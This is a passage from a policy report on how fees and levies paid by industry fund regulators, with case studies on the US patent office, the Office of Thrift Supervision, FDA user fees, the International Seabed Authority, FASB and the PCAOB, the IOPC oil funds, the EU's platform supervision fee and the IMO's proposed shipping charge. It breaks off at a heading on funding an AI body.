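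Higher upfront fees could deter small applicants. In *Framework for Analysis of U.S. Patent Fee Structure Options*, a study for Congress, De Rassenfosse and Jaffe (2024) judged the current approach broadly satisfactory, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Fee Report* (2025). They also found that newcomers made up a falling share of the small applicants who pay reduced fees, and thought that outreach and simpler procedures would help more than deeper discounts. The patent office funded the study, which is a reason for some caution about the verdict, but Jaffe had earlier co-written a book arguing that the office's standards had declined. If discounts do little to attract small applicants, higher examination fees might not drive many away, although deterring people may be easier than attracting them.

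WIPO's international filing fee does not create this incentive, because WIPO keeps the fee whether or not any country later grants a patent.

### Payers that can leave

American banks can choose their supervisor by choosing which kind of charter to hold. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Until 2011, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised thrifts, which specialise in home loans. Both agencies relied on fees from the institutions they supervised, so each lost a bank's fees if the bank switched to a charter under another supervisor.

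The largest thrift, Washington Mutual, paid the OTS at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, according to a Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. That was 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue. The subcommittee found that the OTS identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008 but brought no formal enforcement proceedings, according to the Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*. The agency also resisted efforts by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the bank's secondary regulator, to intervene.

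Washington Mutual's collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. The deposit insurance fund lost nothing, as the Treasury's inspector general testified (Thorson (2010), in *Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson*), but only because JPMorgan Chase agreed to take over the bank. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate subcommittee investigating the collapse, called the relationship between the bank and its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a "clear conflict of interest", according to InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu*.

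Washington Mutual supplied a smaller share of the OTS's income than Verisign supplies of ICANN's, but it could have sought a charter under a different regulator, whereas Verisign cannot run .com under a different coordinator. Countrywide, another large mortgage lender, had changed its charter in 2006 to come under the OTS, so the agency's managers knew that institutions did move. They would not have needed an explicit threat to see that a strict decision might lead Washington Mutual to leave, and that the OTS would then lose its fees.

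It is hard to blame fees alone for the OTS's leniency, given what happened after Congress abolished the agency. In July 2011 the OCC took over supervision of 649 thrifts and the FDIC took over supervision of 59. Granja and Leuz (2022), in *The Death of a Regulator*, compared these thrifts with commercial banks whose supervisors had not changed. After the transfer, the thrifts set aside more money for bad loans, classified more loans as non-performing and wrote off more of them. Each measure rose by 20 to 30 per cent of its average level. The researchers argue that the new supervisors made thrifts admit losses that the OTS had allowed them to play down.

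However, the OCC was also funded by bank fees, and it took on 674 OTS employees. The FDIC gets most of its money from insurance premiums, which banks owe regardless of which agency supervises them. Yet recognised losses rose similarly at thrifts that moved to the OCC and those that moved to the FDIC. Reliance on fees therefore cannot by itself explain why the OTS was so lenient.

The OTS may have been more vulnerable because it depended on one kind of institution and one very large payer. It oversaw only about 765 thrifts in 2009 and would have had no work if they had left, whereas the OCC had a larger and more varied group of banks. Closing the OTS also removed the most lenient choice, and only 88 of the OCC's 649 thrifts moved to another supervisor over roughly the next four years. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the failure of one agency, which may also have been poorly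 led or have habitually deferred to thrifts for reasons unrelated to its fees.

Stricter supervision did not hurt the industry as a whole, either. Granja and Leuz found that thrifts formerly supervised by the OTS increased their small-business lending by about 10 per cent on average. The growth came from well-capitalised thrifts, especially those that had changed how they managed loans and risks, while thrifts with less capital lent less.

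A fee schedule can weaken a regulator's incentive to be lenient. Compliance Alliance's *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* describes a surcharge in the OCC's 2026 schedule for banks with one of the three worst ratings on a five-point scale. A bad rating so brings the OCC more money, though it also gives the bank another reason to leave the OCC. A bank that leaves after the midpoint of a half-year (31 March or 30 September) still owes the full fee for that half-year, but this delays the OCC's loss by a few months at most.

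Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, reported that supervisors were more lenient with banks that paid them higher fees. Larger banks pay higher fees, but they also differ from smaller banks in many other ways that could affect how supervisors treat them, so the result depends on how well the analysis separates the effect of fees from the effect of size. The study is a single working paper and deserves less weight than the patent research.

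#### What the rotation of supervisors shows

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) has the best research design in banking. It compares the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave for the financial health of the same banks. Under a 1994 law, these supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months, so neither can choose the timing to suit a bank's condition.

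Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors offset some of these downgrades by upgrading more often. The difference was largest in the rating for management, where supervisors have the most room for judgement. States whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones had higher rates of bank failure, so federal supervisors seem to have had reason to be stricter.

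State agencies commonly charge the banks they examine, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, their federal counterparts in the study, have generally not charged such banks for examinations. But the rotation does not isolate the effect of this difference in funding, because state and federal supervisors differ in many other ways. Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors were more lenient when the local economy was weak, with unemployment the most important factor, and when they lacked money and trained staff. They found no support for the theory that supervisors go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. Their interpretation changed as the work developed, since the abstract of an earlier version of *Inconsistent Regulators* had attributed some of the difference to capture by industry.

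Another of the study's results bears more directly on the power to leave. Banks' decisions to enter or relocate to a state were related to the gap between its supervisor's ratings and those of federal supervisors. If banks consider leniency when they choose a location, a supervisor that needs their fees has a reason to offer it. That last step is an inference that the study does not test.

*Bank Supervision* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2020) reviews the wider research and finds mixed evidence on whether supervisors' incentives affect their decisions. It reports that more recent work suggests capture may not play a large role in the United States and Europe. Hirtle and Kovner work at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks, and the studies they discuss deal mainly with careers and local politics, so their review does little to settle whether fees matter.

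### Fees agreed with industry

Before the early 1990s, drug companies complained that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took too long to review new medicines, and the agency lacked the staff to go faster. A 1992 law, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, let it charge the companies and hire more reviewers with the money. In return, the FDA promised to meet deadlines. It now aims to reach a decision, either approval or refusal, on 90 per cent of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review, and on 90 per cent of priority applications within six.

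The law expires every five years. Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate the fees and performance goals with industry associations, consult patient and consumer groups separately, and then send the package to Congress. Unlike ICANN's registrars, drug companies have no formal vote on what they pay. But fees supply around two-thirds of the money for the FDA's human drugs programme, so lawmakers who rejected the package close to the deadline would risk leaving the programme unable to pay much of its staff. That would hurt the companies too, because they cannot sell a new drug in the United States without FDA approval, and this limits how hard they can bargain.

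In the financial year that ended in September 2026, a company paid the FDA about $4.7 million to submit an application with clinical data, whatever the outcome. It also owed about $442,000 a year for each approved product that the programme covered. These annual charges raise about 80 per cent of the fee income, so the FDA depends on products it has approved much as the patent office depends on patents it has granted. However, a formula in the law sets the total for each year, and the FDA works out the individual rates from that total. Approving one more drug therefore mostly spreads the same total over more products and does little for the agency's budget.

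#### Speed and staff

The fees that drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration sped up its reviews. The US General Accounting Office reported in *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. About 3.1 per cent of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees were later withdrawn because of safety problems, compared with 3.5 per cent of those approved in the eight years after. That difference is small, though it was larger over some shorter periods.

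Carpenter and colleagues (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, found that review times depended more on the number of staff than on whether fees or taxes paid for them. This suggests that Congress could have achieved much of the same speed with public money. But it had not done so before 1992, which remains a good practical argument for the fees.

Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs under the law saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the upper limit on the harm at about 56,000 years of life, the total lost to drugs that companies submitted under the fee system and later withdrew for safety reasons. This is an upper limit because some of those drugs would have reached the market anyway. The estimate leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale, but the benefits would probably still be larger.

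#### Approvals close to the deadline

The best evidence of harm concerns the timing of decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that FDA approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were about five and a half times as high for these drugs as for drugs approved at other times, and the odds of a new warning of the most serious kind were more than four times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimates were very imprecise. FDA staff also disputed some of the data, and the researchers made corrections. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

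*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) covers 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Products approved near a deadline had safety events at about 1.9 times the rate of the others. Selection may explain part of the difference, because reviewers are likely to use all the available time on a drug that worries them. But the deadline may also have led them to stop asking questions too soon, and studies of this kind cannot fully separate the two explanations.

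The findings on average safety and on deadlines are compatible, because extra reviewers may have improved most decisions while the deadlines made a few worse. The deadlines are also not evidence that the FDA favours companies because they pay it, since lawmakers could attach the same deadlines to tax money and the agency would face the same rush. The fee negotiations matter because they give the industry a regular chance to ask for faster reviews, which it values more than some other parts of the FDA's work.

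This influence also affected how the FDA could spend the money. The early fee laws reserved the fees for reviewing applications, so the FDA could not use them to monitor drugs already on sale. Congress allowed some spending on monitoring in 2002. In 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx had been withdrawn over heart risks, it removed the main time limit on that spending. An agency can judge each application honestly and still neglect work that the firms paying it did not ask for.

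The current agreement expires at the end of September 2027. The FDA began preparing for the next one with a public meeting in July 2025 and is legally required to send recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027. Any promise of faster decisions should come with enough reviewers to keep it and enough money to monitor the drugs after approval.

### A body that needs its industry to exist

The International Seabed Authority (ISA) controls mineral exploration and mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires it to organise mining for the benefit of humanity and to protect the marine environment from its effects. By mid-2025 the ISA had issued about 30 exploration contracts but had not authorised any commercial mining.

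Contractors currently pay the ISA fairly little. In the early 2020s, each owed about $80,000 a year towards the ISA's overheads, and an application to explore for polymetallic nodules (lumps of metal-rich rock) cost $500,000. The annual charges brought in about $2.4 million, roughly a fifth of the ISA's yearly budget of about $11 million. Member states contributed most of the rest.

Mining royalties could replace the dues that members pay for the ISA's administration. Under the convention, members pay only until the ISA has enough income from other sources, and royalties are the most likely source. The ISA's council has considered a royalty that would start at about 2 per cent of the value of the metal and rise to about 6 per cent. At 2 per cent, every $1 billion of metal would bring in $20 million, nearly twice the ISA's yearly budget. The ISA would have to share what remained after its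 own costs, with particular regard for developing countries. Its members therefore also have a financial interest in mining, because they would receive some of the money and no longer owe dues.

Critics accuse the ISA's secretariat of favouring the industry. In 2022 Lipton reported in *The New York Times* (*Secret Data, Tiny Islands and a Quest for Treasure on the Ocean Floor*) that the secretariat had given mining executives data on some of the most valuable areas, which the ISA had set aside for developing countries. The executives' business later became part of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that now works with Nauru and Tonga. Both the company and the ISA denied doing anything improper. In 2023 a German minister complained that Michael Lodge, then secretary-general, had taken sides in members' debates over how fast to proceed. Lodge rejected the accusation. The secretariat's defenders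 point out that the convention requires it to prepare for mining, and that member states make the decisions.

Nobody has tied a particular decision by the International Seabed Authority (ISA) to expected royalties. Its officials are accused of closeness to one company and of supporting mining, and both could come from the ISA's mandate. The International Atomic Energy Agency also promotes an industry while guarding against some of its dangers, and governments provide most of its money. If members' dues funded the ISA entirely, its staff would still have to prepare for mining and might still see a working mine as proof of success.

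The ISA's members do not seem to have been in a hurry to earn royalties. In 2021 Nauru invoked a rule that gave the council two years to finish its mining regulations. The council missed the July 2023 deadline and had still not adopted them two years later, while a growing number of governments called for a pause or moratorium. In August 2024 the members replaced Lodge with Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer, by 79 votes to 34.

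Delay is risky for the ISA, though, because contractors may be able to get permits elsewhere. The United States does not belong to the convention and has its own 1980 law on seabed mining. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under that law, and within days The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for one. The ISA objected that no state may authorise mining in these areas on its own, and in July its council asked for an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations. If companies can mine under American permits, the ISA will find it harder to insist on strict rules or high royalties, just as the OTS would have found it harder to be strict with a thrift that could change its charter.

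### Which features of a fee produce leniency

These cases suggest that the terms of a fee matter more than whether industry pays it. The table separates the features that probably encourage leniency from those that do not.

| Feature | Probable effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval earns the regulator more, and it can keep the money | More approvals, especially when money is short | Good: Frakes and Wasserman on the patent office |
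| Applicants pay the same whatever the decision | No reward for approval, but a reason to seek more applications | Indirect: WIPO's fees |
| The law sets total income in advance | Little gain from any one approval | Indirect: the structure of drug fees |
| A large payer can choose another regulator | More leniency, particularly if the regulator has few other payers | Suggestive: the OTS |
| Poorly run firms pay more | Less leniency, unless those firms can leave | Untested: the OCC's surcharge |
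| Industry negotiates deadlines along with the fees | Faster decisions, and perhaps worse ones near the deadline | Fairly good, but about deadlines and not payment |
| Most future income depends on a new industry | A preference for letting the industry begin | Weak: accusations against the ISA |

The patent office and the FDA both collect large sums on things they have already approved. The patent office's income depended on how many patents it granted and how long owners kept them, whereas the drug law largely fixes the FDA's total fee income before the agency makes its decisions. Fixing the total in advance is one way to avoid rewarding approval. Another is to charge the full cost of a review at the start, although this could exclude small applicants.

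Fixing a regulator's total fee income can also make it lenient if its workload grows faster than its budget. The patent office granted patents most readily when it lacked the money to clear its backlog, and state bank supervisors were more lenient where they lacked money and trained staff. The drug law deals with part of this problem by adjusting the FDA's total for inflation and workload. A tax-funded regulator with a fixed budget would face the same pressure without such adjustments.

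## How compulsory levies on companies are set, collected and contested

A company buys nothing with a compulsory levy, so it cannot bargain by threatening to take its business elsewhere. Shrinking its levy base or leaving the market would usually cost it far more than the levy. It has more to gain by lobbying lawmakers for a smaller charge or a different base, or by asking a court to overturn the calculation.

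Lawmakers can fix the total a levy must raise and divide it among the payers, or they can fix a price per unit and accept whatever it brings in. Payers have a reason to quarrel over a fixed total, because an exemption for one company raises the bills of the others, whereas they all gain if a fixed price is lowered. Levies with a fixed total already support public bodies in accounting, oil transport and social media, and New York has adopted a compulsory charge on large AI developers. Governments have been trying since 2025 to adopt a fixed price on ships' emissions.

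### American accounting standards after Enron

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes the rules that American companies follow when they report their profits. Until 2002 its parent foundation raised part of its money from donors, including companies and accounting firms that had to apply the rules.

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after using off-the-books partnerships to hide losses. Senate investigators later found an email that David Duncan, the partner who led Enron's audit at the accounting firm Andersen, had sent to colleagues that February. The Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2002) includes the full text. Duncan wrote that Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, had asked Enron's chairman to give $100,000 a year for five years to the international accounting standard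 setter in London, whose trustees Volcker led. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, was inclined to agree, "given Enron's desire to increase their exposure and influence in rulemaking broadly", but he wanted to know whether the money would bring any formal or informal access, such as meetings with the trustees.

The email is good evidence of what Enron hoped to gain, although Duncan was relaying Causey's question in his own words. It does not show that a standard setter offered access or changed a rule. Senator Carl Levin said Enron appeared to have pledged the money but not paid it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Plan Sought to Shift Blame*, and other companies had received similar requests. Duncan also mentioned that, at an Andersen colleague's request, he had recently asked Enron to consider funding FASB. The auditor was therefore asking its client to fund the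 body whose rules it was supposed to check that client against. Outsiders could reasonably distrust that arrangement even if nobody received a favour.

In the 1990s, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) tried to make companies deduct the cost of executives' share options from their reported profits. Companies and audit firms fought the plan, and FASB settled for a footnote in the accounts, according to a summary that Levin and other senators circulated with a bill on the subject. Compulsory funding would not have prevented this, because companies did not need to donate to FASB to influence it.

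#### How the fee works

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced the donations with an annual accounting support fee. FASB's parent foundation approves a budget each November and sends it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets and reviews the fee. The fee cannot exceed the part of the budget that the law allows FASB to recover. A collection agent then bills companies with publicly traded securities, which must pay under securities law:

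company's fee = total fee × (company's average market value ÷ average market value of all paying companies)

In 2024, 8,706 companies paid $42.9 million, an average of about $4,900 each, according to CFO Dive. The total fell to $32.8 million in 2025 and by another 11 per cent in 2026, to roughly $29 million. A company with 5 per cent of the total market value would owe about $1.5 million of that, a trivial sum for a company of that size.

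The fee covers just over half of FASB's $55.3 million budget. FASB may also earn money in other ways, such as selling publications, if the SEC judges that doing so does not endanger its independence. The foundation has told the SEC that it accepts no contributions from the accounting profession, according to the SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board (“FASB”) Accounting Support Fee* (2025).

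A similar fee supports FASB's sister organisation, the Governmental Accounting Standards Board (GASB), which writes accounting standards for state and local governments. Brokers pay it in proportion to their trading in municipal bonds, and their self-regulatory body, FINRA, will collect $15.75 million from them in 2026. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-08* (2026) explains that a firm owing less than $25 in a quarter pays nothing and that the other firms make up the difference. Brokers do not have to follow GASB's standards, so they have less reason than most fee-payers to try to capture it.

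#### What the SEC can do with its control of the budget

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and is funded by the same kind of levy. Under the act, neither the PCAOB nor FASB needs Congress to appropriate its money. The SEC must approve the PCAOB's whole budget, but it only reviews FASB's fee.

The SEC responded by letter to the PCAOB's draft budget in November 2025 and approved a final version in January 2026. Spending fell by 9.4 per cent to $362 million. The fee fell by 18.4 per cent, from $375.9 million to $306 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. CFO Dive reported that the SEC also cut the chair's pay by 52 per cent and other board members' pay by 42 per cent. FASB's budget fell by only about 1 per cent.

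The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the PCAOB's fee "functions as a tax on public companies", according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). Some observers saw the SEC's cuts to the PCAOB's income as an attempt to weaken enforcement. They may also have been ordinary cost-saving, since the SEC had lost 15 per cent of its own staff. In either case, a government agency made the cuts on behalf of the companies paying the levy, which had not withheld anything themselves.

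A 2011 law that automatically reduces federal spending also limits the PCAOB. The government's budget office applies the law to the PCAOB even though the levy is not taxpayers' money. In 2026 the PCAOB must hold back $20.6 million, or 5.7 per cent of its budget, but it can use the $22.8 million it held back in 2025, so the law mostly delays spending by a year (SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026)).

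Sarbanes-Oxley compels payment only to American bodies. It gave the London standard setter, for which Volcker had been raising money, no power to charge anyone.

### Oil companies that pay an international fund directly

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds can charge companies compulsory levies. These intergovernmental bodies compensate fishermen, hotel owners, public authorities and others for tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance does not cover the damage. The main one, the 1992 Fund, had 122 member states in November 2025, according to the Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*. The 1992 Fund invoices companies directly, and their payments never pass through a national treasury.

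#### Reports and invoices

Any company, public or private, that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year must contribute. The oil counts each time it enters storage at a port, even if it came from the same country or will soon leave on another ship. It also counts if it is unloaded in a non-member state and then carried overland into a member state, so companies cannot use that route to avoid the levy. Transfers between ships do not count. Each government must report the name and address of every contributor in its territory and the tonnage each one received.

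Member states meet in November to decide how much the 1992 Fund needs. It divides that sum by the total tonnage and bills each company for its share, usually payable by 1 March. According to figures from IOPC Funds (2025), the levy due in March 2026 had four parts. The last column gives the bill for an imaginary refinery that received 10 million tonnes in each of the relevant years.

| Purpose | Total levy | Year of oil receipts | Pence per tonne | Refinery's bill |
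|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration and smaller claims | £8.0 million | 2024 | 0.55 | £55,355 |
| *Bow Jubail* spill, 2018 | £6.5 million | 2017 | 0.42 | £42,006 |
| *Princess Empress* spill, 2023 | £5.0 million | 2022 | 0.35 | £34,586 |
| *Marine Honour* spill, 2024 | £15.0 million | 2023 | 1.04 | £104,126 |
| Total | £34.5 million | | 2.36 | £236,073 |

Companies pay for a major spill according to the oil they received in the year before it happened, so they cannot avoid paying by cutting their imports afterwards. A refinery that closed in 2019 would still owe its share for the *Bow Jubail* spill.

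This income rises and falls with accidents. After the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, companies had to pay £75 million in a single instalment. In four of the years since 1996, they paid no levy for administration and smaller claims. The 1992 Fund returns what it does not need. It collected £118 million for the *Erika* spill of 1999 and later gave back £51.2 million. Its administrative budget is small, at £5.9 million for 2026, according to the International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*.

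#### Missing reports and unpaid bills

Companies have paid 98 per cent of the contributions due on the reports that governments submitted. Getting governments to submit the reports is harder. IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 30 member states with reports outstanding at the end of 2025. Seven had more than five years of reports outstanding, and the Dominican Republic had submitted nothing for any year since 1999. A government generally does not owe the money itself, but it can spare its companies a bill by not submitting reports.

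The members have adopted two remedies. Since 2016 the 1992 Fund has delayed payment of a government's own claims if its reports or its companies' contributions are at least two years overdue. The rule applied to 16 states at the end of 2025. It covers only claims by public authorities, so it does not delay payments to private claimants such as fishermen. Since 2023 the director has also been able to send invoices based on estimated tonnages.

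The amount of missing money is probably small. The 2026 invoices were based on a total tonnage, including estimates, that was only about 1.4 per cent above what states had reported for 2024 by the end of 2025. The estimates may not cover every missing report, but the states with the worst reporting records are mostly small importers.

International sanctions can interrupt a levy without any decision by the companies that pay it or the body that collects it. Lloyd's List's *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund* reports that sanctions have prevented payments from Iran and that the Funds have waived the interest charged to Iran since 2023. Oil spills there are still covered.

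#### The largest payers

Companies in India received 17.3 per cent of the oil that counted towards contributions in 2024, followed by those in Japan with 10.0 per cent and South Korea with 9.8 per cent. The concentration index by country is about 0.07, roughly half that for WIPO's patent applications. If every Indian company stopped paying, the 1992 Fund would lose about £6 million of a £34.5 million levy. The Fund plans to hold £19 million in working capital in 2026, so it could cover that loss for a few years.

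Large payers have had more success in negotiations over the treaties. The Supplementary Fund, which offers its 33 members extra compensation, began with a rule that companies in one country could not pay more than 20 per cent of the total. In 2006 Japan reported 31.6 per cent of the oil, so companies elsewhere had to pay the difference. The rule lapsed in 2010, once the members' combined oil receipts were large enough. In November 2025 India submitted a paper to the 1992 Fund's members about calling a conference to revise the Fund's convention, according to the agenda in IOPC Funds (2025). India could ask for a similar limit at such a conference, though it may have other changes in mind.

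Member states set the levy, and the oil companies that pay it have no vote. In 2024, 38 member states received no oil that counted towards the levy, so their coasts were protected at other countries' expense. The Supplementary Fund reduces this problem by treating each member as if it received at least a million tonnes. If a member's companies received less, its government pays the difference. An agreement with the shipowners' insurers also gives oil receivers some protection against paying too much compared with shipowners. If a review finds that either industry has borne more than 60 per cent of the cost of claims, the two sides must look for a way to correct the imbalance. The next review was due in 2026.

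### The EU's fee on large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the European Commission to supervise online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run them pay for this supervision through a fee, capped at 0.05 per cent of each company's worldwide net income. News reports often describe this maximum as the rate.

The Commission first estimates what supervision will cost in the coming year. It divides this sum among the services according to their average monthly users in the EU, adjusting for any it supervises for only part of the year. It then applies the 0.05 per cent limit to each company and spreads any amount above the limit among companies still below it.

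A company that made a loss in the previous year has a limit of zero and pays nothing, however many users it has. Suppose supervision costs €40 million and four platforms have equal numbers of users. Each would owe €10 million, but if one made a loss, the other three would owe €13.3 million each, provided their profits were large enough. Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle* reports that Meta and TikTok complained that the calculation burdened profitable companies while exempting loss-making rivals with large user bases.

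They have a point, because losing money does not make a platform easier to supervise. The limit protects companies that might struggle to pay, but companies can lower their reported profits through accounting choices more easily than they can hide tens of millions of users.

The fees are small for the largest companies. The first round raised about €45 million. Meta expected to pay €11 million, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees*. This is almost exactly 0.05 per cent of Meta's 2022 profit of $23.2 billion, so its fee was probably determined by its profit rather than its number of users. If so, charging loss-making platforms would have lowered Meta's fee only if it had brought Meta's share below the 0.05 per cent limit.

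#### Why the court annulled the decisions

Companies count users in different ways, and some had asked the Commission to keep their figures confidential. The Commission therefore bought data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and applied one method to every platform. It attached a description of the method to each company's fee decision in November 2023, and Meta and TikTok then sued.

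In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the EU General Court accepted the common method because the Commission had good reason to doubt that the companies' own figures were comparable, and dividing the bill depended on each service's size relative to the others. The Commission still lost, because it had attached the method to individual fee decisions, while the Digital Services Act requires it to set out the detailed methodology for the fee in a "delegated act". It had therefore avoided the scrutiny that delegated acts receive. The Commission must consult experts from the member states before adopting one, and the European Parliament and the national governments in the Council can then object.

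On 10 September 2025 the court annulled the decisions that set TikTok's and Meta's fees, in parallel cases. It did not rule on TikTok's other arguments, including the one about the income limit, so the complaint about loss-making platforms remains undecided.

The companies got no money back. The court had found no error in their basic obligation to pay, and it thought immediate refunds could leave the Commission without the means to supervise them, so it kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months after its judgments became final. Judges in some legal systems, though not all, can therefore preserve the income from a levy while the regulator corrects its mistake.

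The Commission at first called the ruling a formal correction of procedure and said it had 12 months to adopt a delegated act. It could do so by amending its existing fee regulation or writing a new one (de la Vega (2025), *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee*). But it also appealed (Brandstätter (2025), *Meta, TikTok facing EU Commission appeal against supervisory fee court ruling*), and notices in the EU's Official Journal confirmed appeals in both cases in January 2026 (MLex (2026), *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission*). An appeal prevents a judgment from becoming final, so the 12 months do not begin until the Court of Justice decides.

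The platforms had no agreed role in setting this fee, unlike American drug companies, which negotiate theirs with the regulator every five years. That limits the platforms' influence, but it may also make them more willing to sue. The Commission could have avoided this defeat by putting its method of counting users through the required procedure at the start.

### A proposed charge on ship emissions

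The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, makes safety and pollution rules for ships. In April 2025 its members agreed on a "net-zero framework" that would charge ships for using dirty fuel. The charge would be based on emissions intensity, the greenhouse gases a ship's fuel produces per unit of energy.

The framework set two limits for each year from 2028 to 2035, one easier and one stricter. Ships above either limit would have to buy "remedial units". In the first years these would cost $380 per tonne of emissions above the easier limit and $100 per tonne between the two. For 2028 the limits were 4 per cent and 17 per cent below a reference level. A ship using fuel at the reference level would therefore pay $2,820 for every 100 tonnes it emitted, with 4 tonnes charged at $380 each and 13 at $100.

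The payments would go to a new international fund, mainly to help developing countries reduce their shipping emissions. Estimates in 2025 put the total at around $10 billion a year. The IMO itself would still rely on its members' dues, but the fund under its authority would take in far more than the UN's regular budget.

#### The postponement and the American campaign

The IMO framework needed one more vote, in October 2025. The United States threatened governments that supported it with visa restrictions, extra port fees and other penalties. Saudi Arabia then proposed delaying the decision for a year, and members agreed by 57 votes to 49. IMO dues depend on the size of a country's merchant fleet, so the United States pays only a small part of the budget. It could not have gained much by withholding its dues, and relied on threatening other governments instead.

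The IMO's Net-Zero Framework survived talks in September 2026 largely intact, despite another attempt by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, 2026). Most countries still supported the two limits and the fund when members met in London at the end of November (World Resources Institute, *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, 2026). But the meeting ended on 4 December without a decision. The United States rejects any global carbon levy and has proposed a voluntary reward scheme (MarineLink, *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*, 2026). Talks will resume in April 2027. The charge cannot now begin before 2029, and ships would first have to comply in 2030.

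The members did approve a weaker text as a basis for further talks. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the text would replace the two limits with a single one that splits at a later, unspecified date. It would also let companies invest in projects that reduce shipping emissions, and possibly earn a return, instead of paying into the fund.

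This second change would defeat much of the purpose of a levy, because companies that choose the projects control where the money goes, much as a donor does by earmarking. A delegate told Carbon Brief that most of the money would then go to commercially attractive projects, and that small island states would be the last to benefit. The text includes provisions for countries vulnerable to climate change, but nobody has yet worked out how the option would operate.

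The strongest opposition to the deal came from governments, particularly those of countries that sell shipping fuel, rather than from shipowners. The International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' international association, said it was disappointed by the lack of a deal and called for a single global system to replace separate national and regional carbon charges, according to Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Owners have reasons to want a deal, since one global charge may be cheaper than several overlapping ones and the ships they order will run for decades.

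### Why governments accepted one international levy and not the other

| | Base | Rate | Collector | Yearly yield | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US accounting fee | Companies' market value | Allowed costs, shared by value | Agent for the standard setter | About $29 million (2026) | SEC control over the fee |
| Oil pollution levy | Tonnes of oil received by sea | Expected costs and claims, shared by tonnage | The Funds | £34.5 million (due March 2026) | Governments that do not report |
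| EU platform fee | Monthly users, with an income limit | Supervision costs, shared by users | European Commission | About €45 million (first round) | Disputes over counting users and the exemption for losses |
| Shipping charge (proposed) | Emissions above yearly limits | $100 or $380 a tonne at first | New fund under the IMO | Perhaps $10 billion | Governments that prevent its adoption |

The accounting and platform fees are backed by a legislature and courts. The oil levy and the shipping charge both depend on agreement among states, but the oil levy has operated for decades and the shipping charge has stalled twice.

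One likely reason is that the shipping charge would raise more than 200 times as much as the latest oil levy. The charge also aims to change which fuels ships buy, which threatens the exports of some IMO members, while an oil levy of about two pence a tonne doesn't threaten any country's exports. Governments also have a clear incentive to join the oil funds, which cover only members' coasts.

The oil funds could also start without every country joining. The United States has never joined the 1992 Fund and has its own system for oil spills. China's membership covers only Hong Kong, so oil received on the Chinese mainland is not levied. These gaps make the levy base smaller, but the fund can still compensate victims on its members' coasts. A shipping charge that covered only some countries would be harder to run, because ships move between ports and owners want the same rules everywhere.

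A levy that covered only an international body's staff and running costs would be much closer in size to the oil levy than to the shipping charge. That should make it easier to agree on, though a government that objects in principle to an international body taxing its companies might still oppose it.

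## Proposals to fund an AI body from compute levies, licences or audit fees

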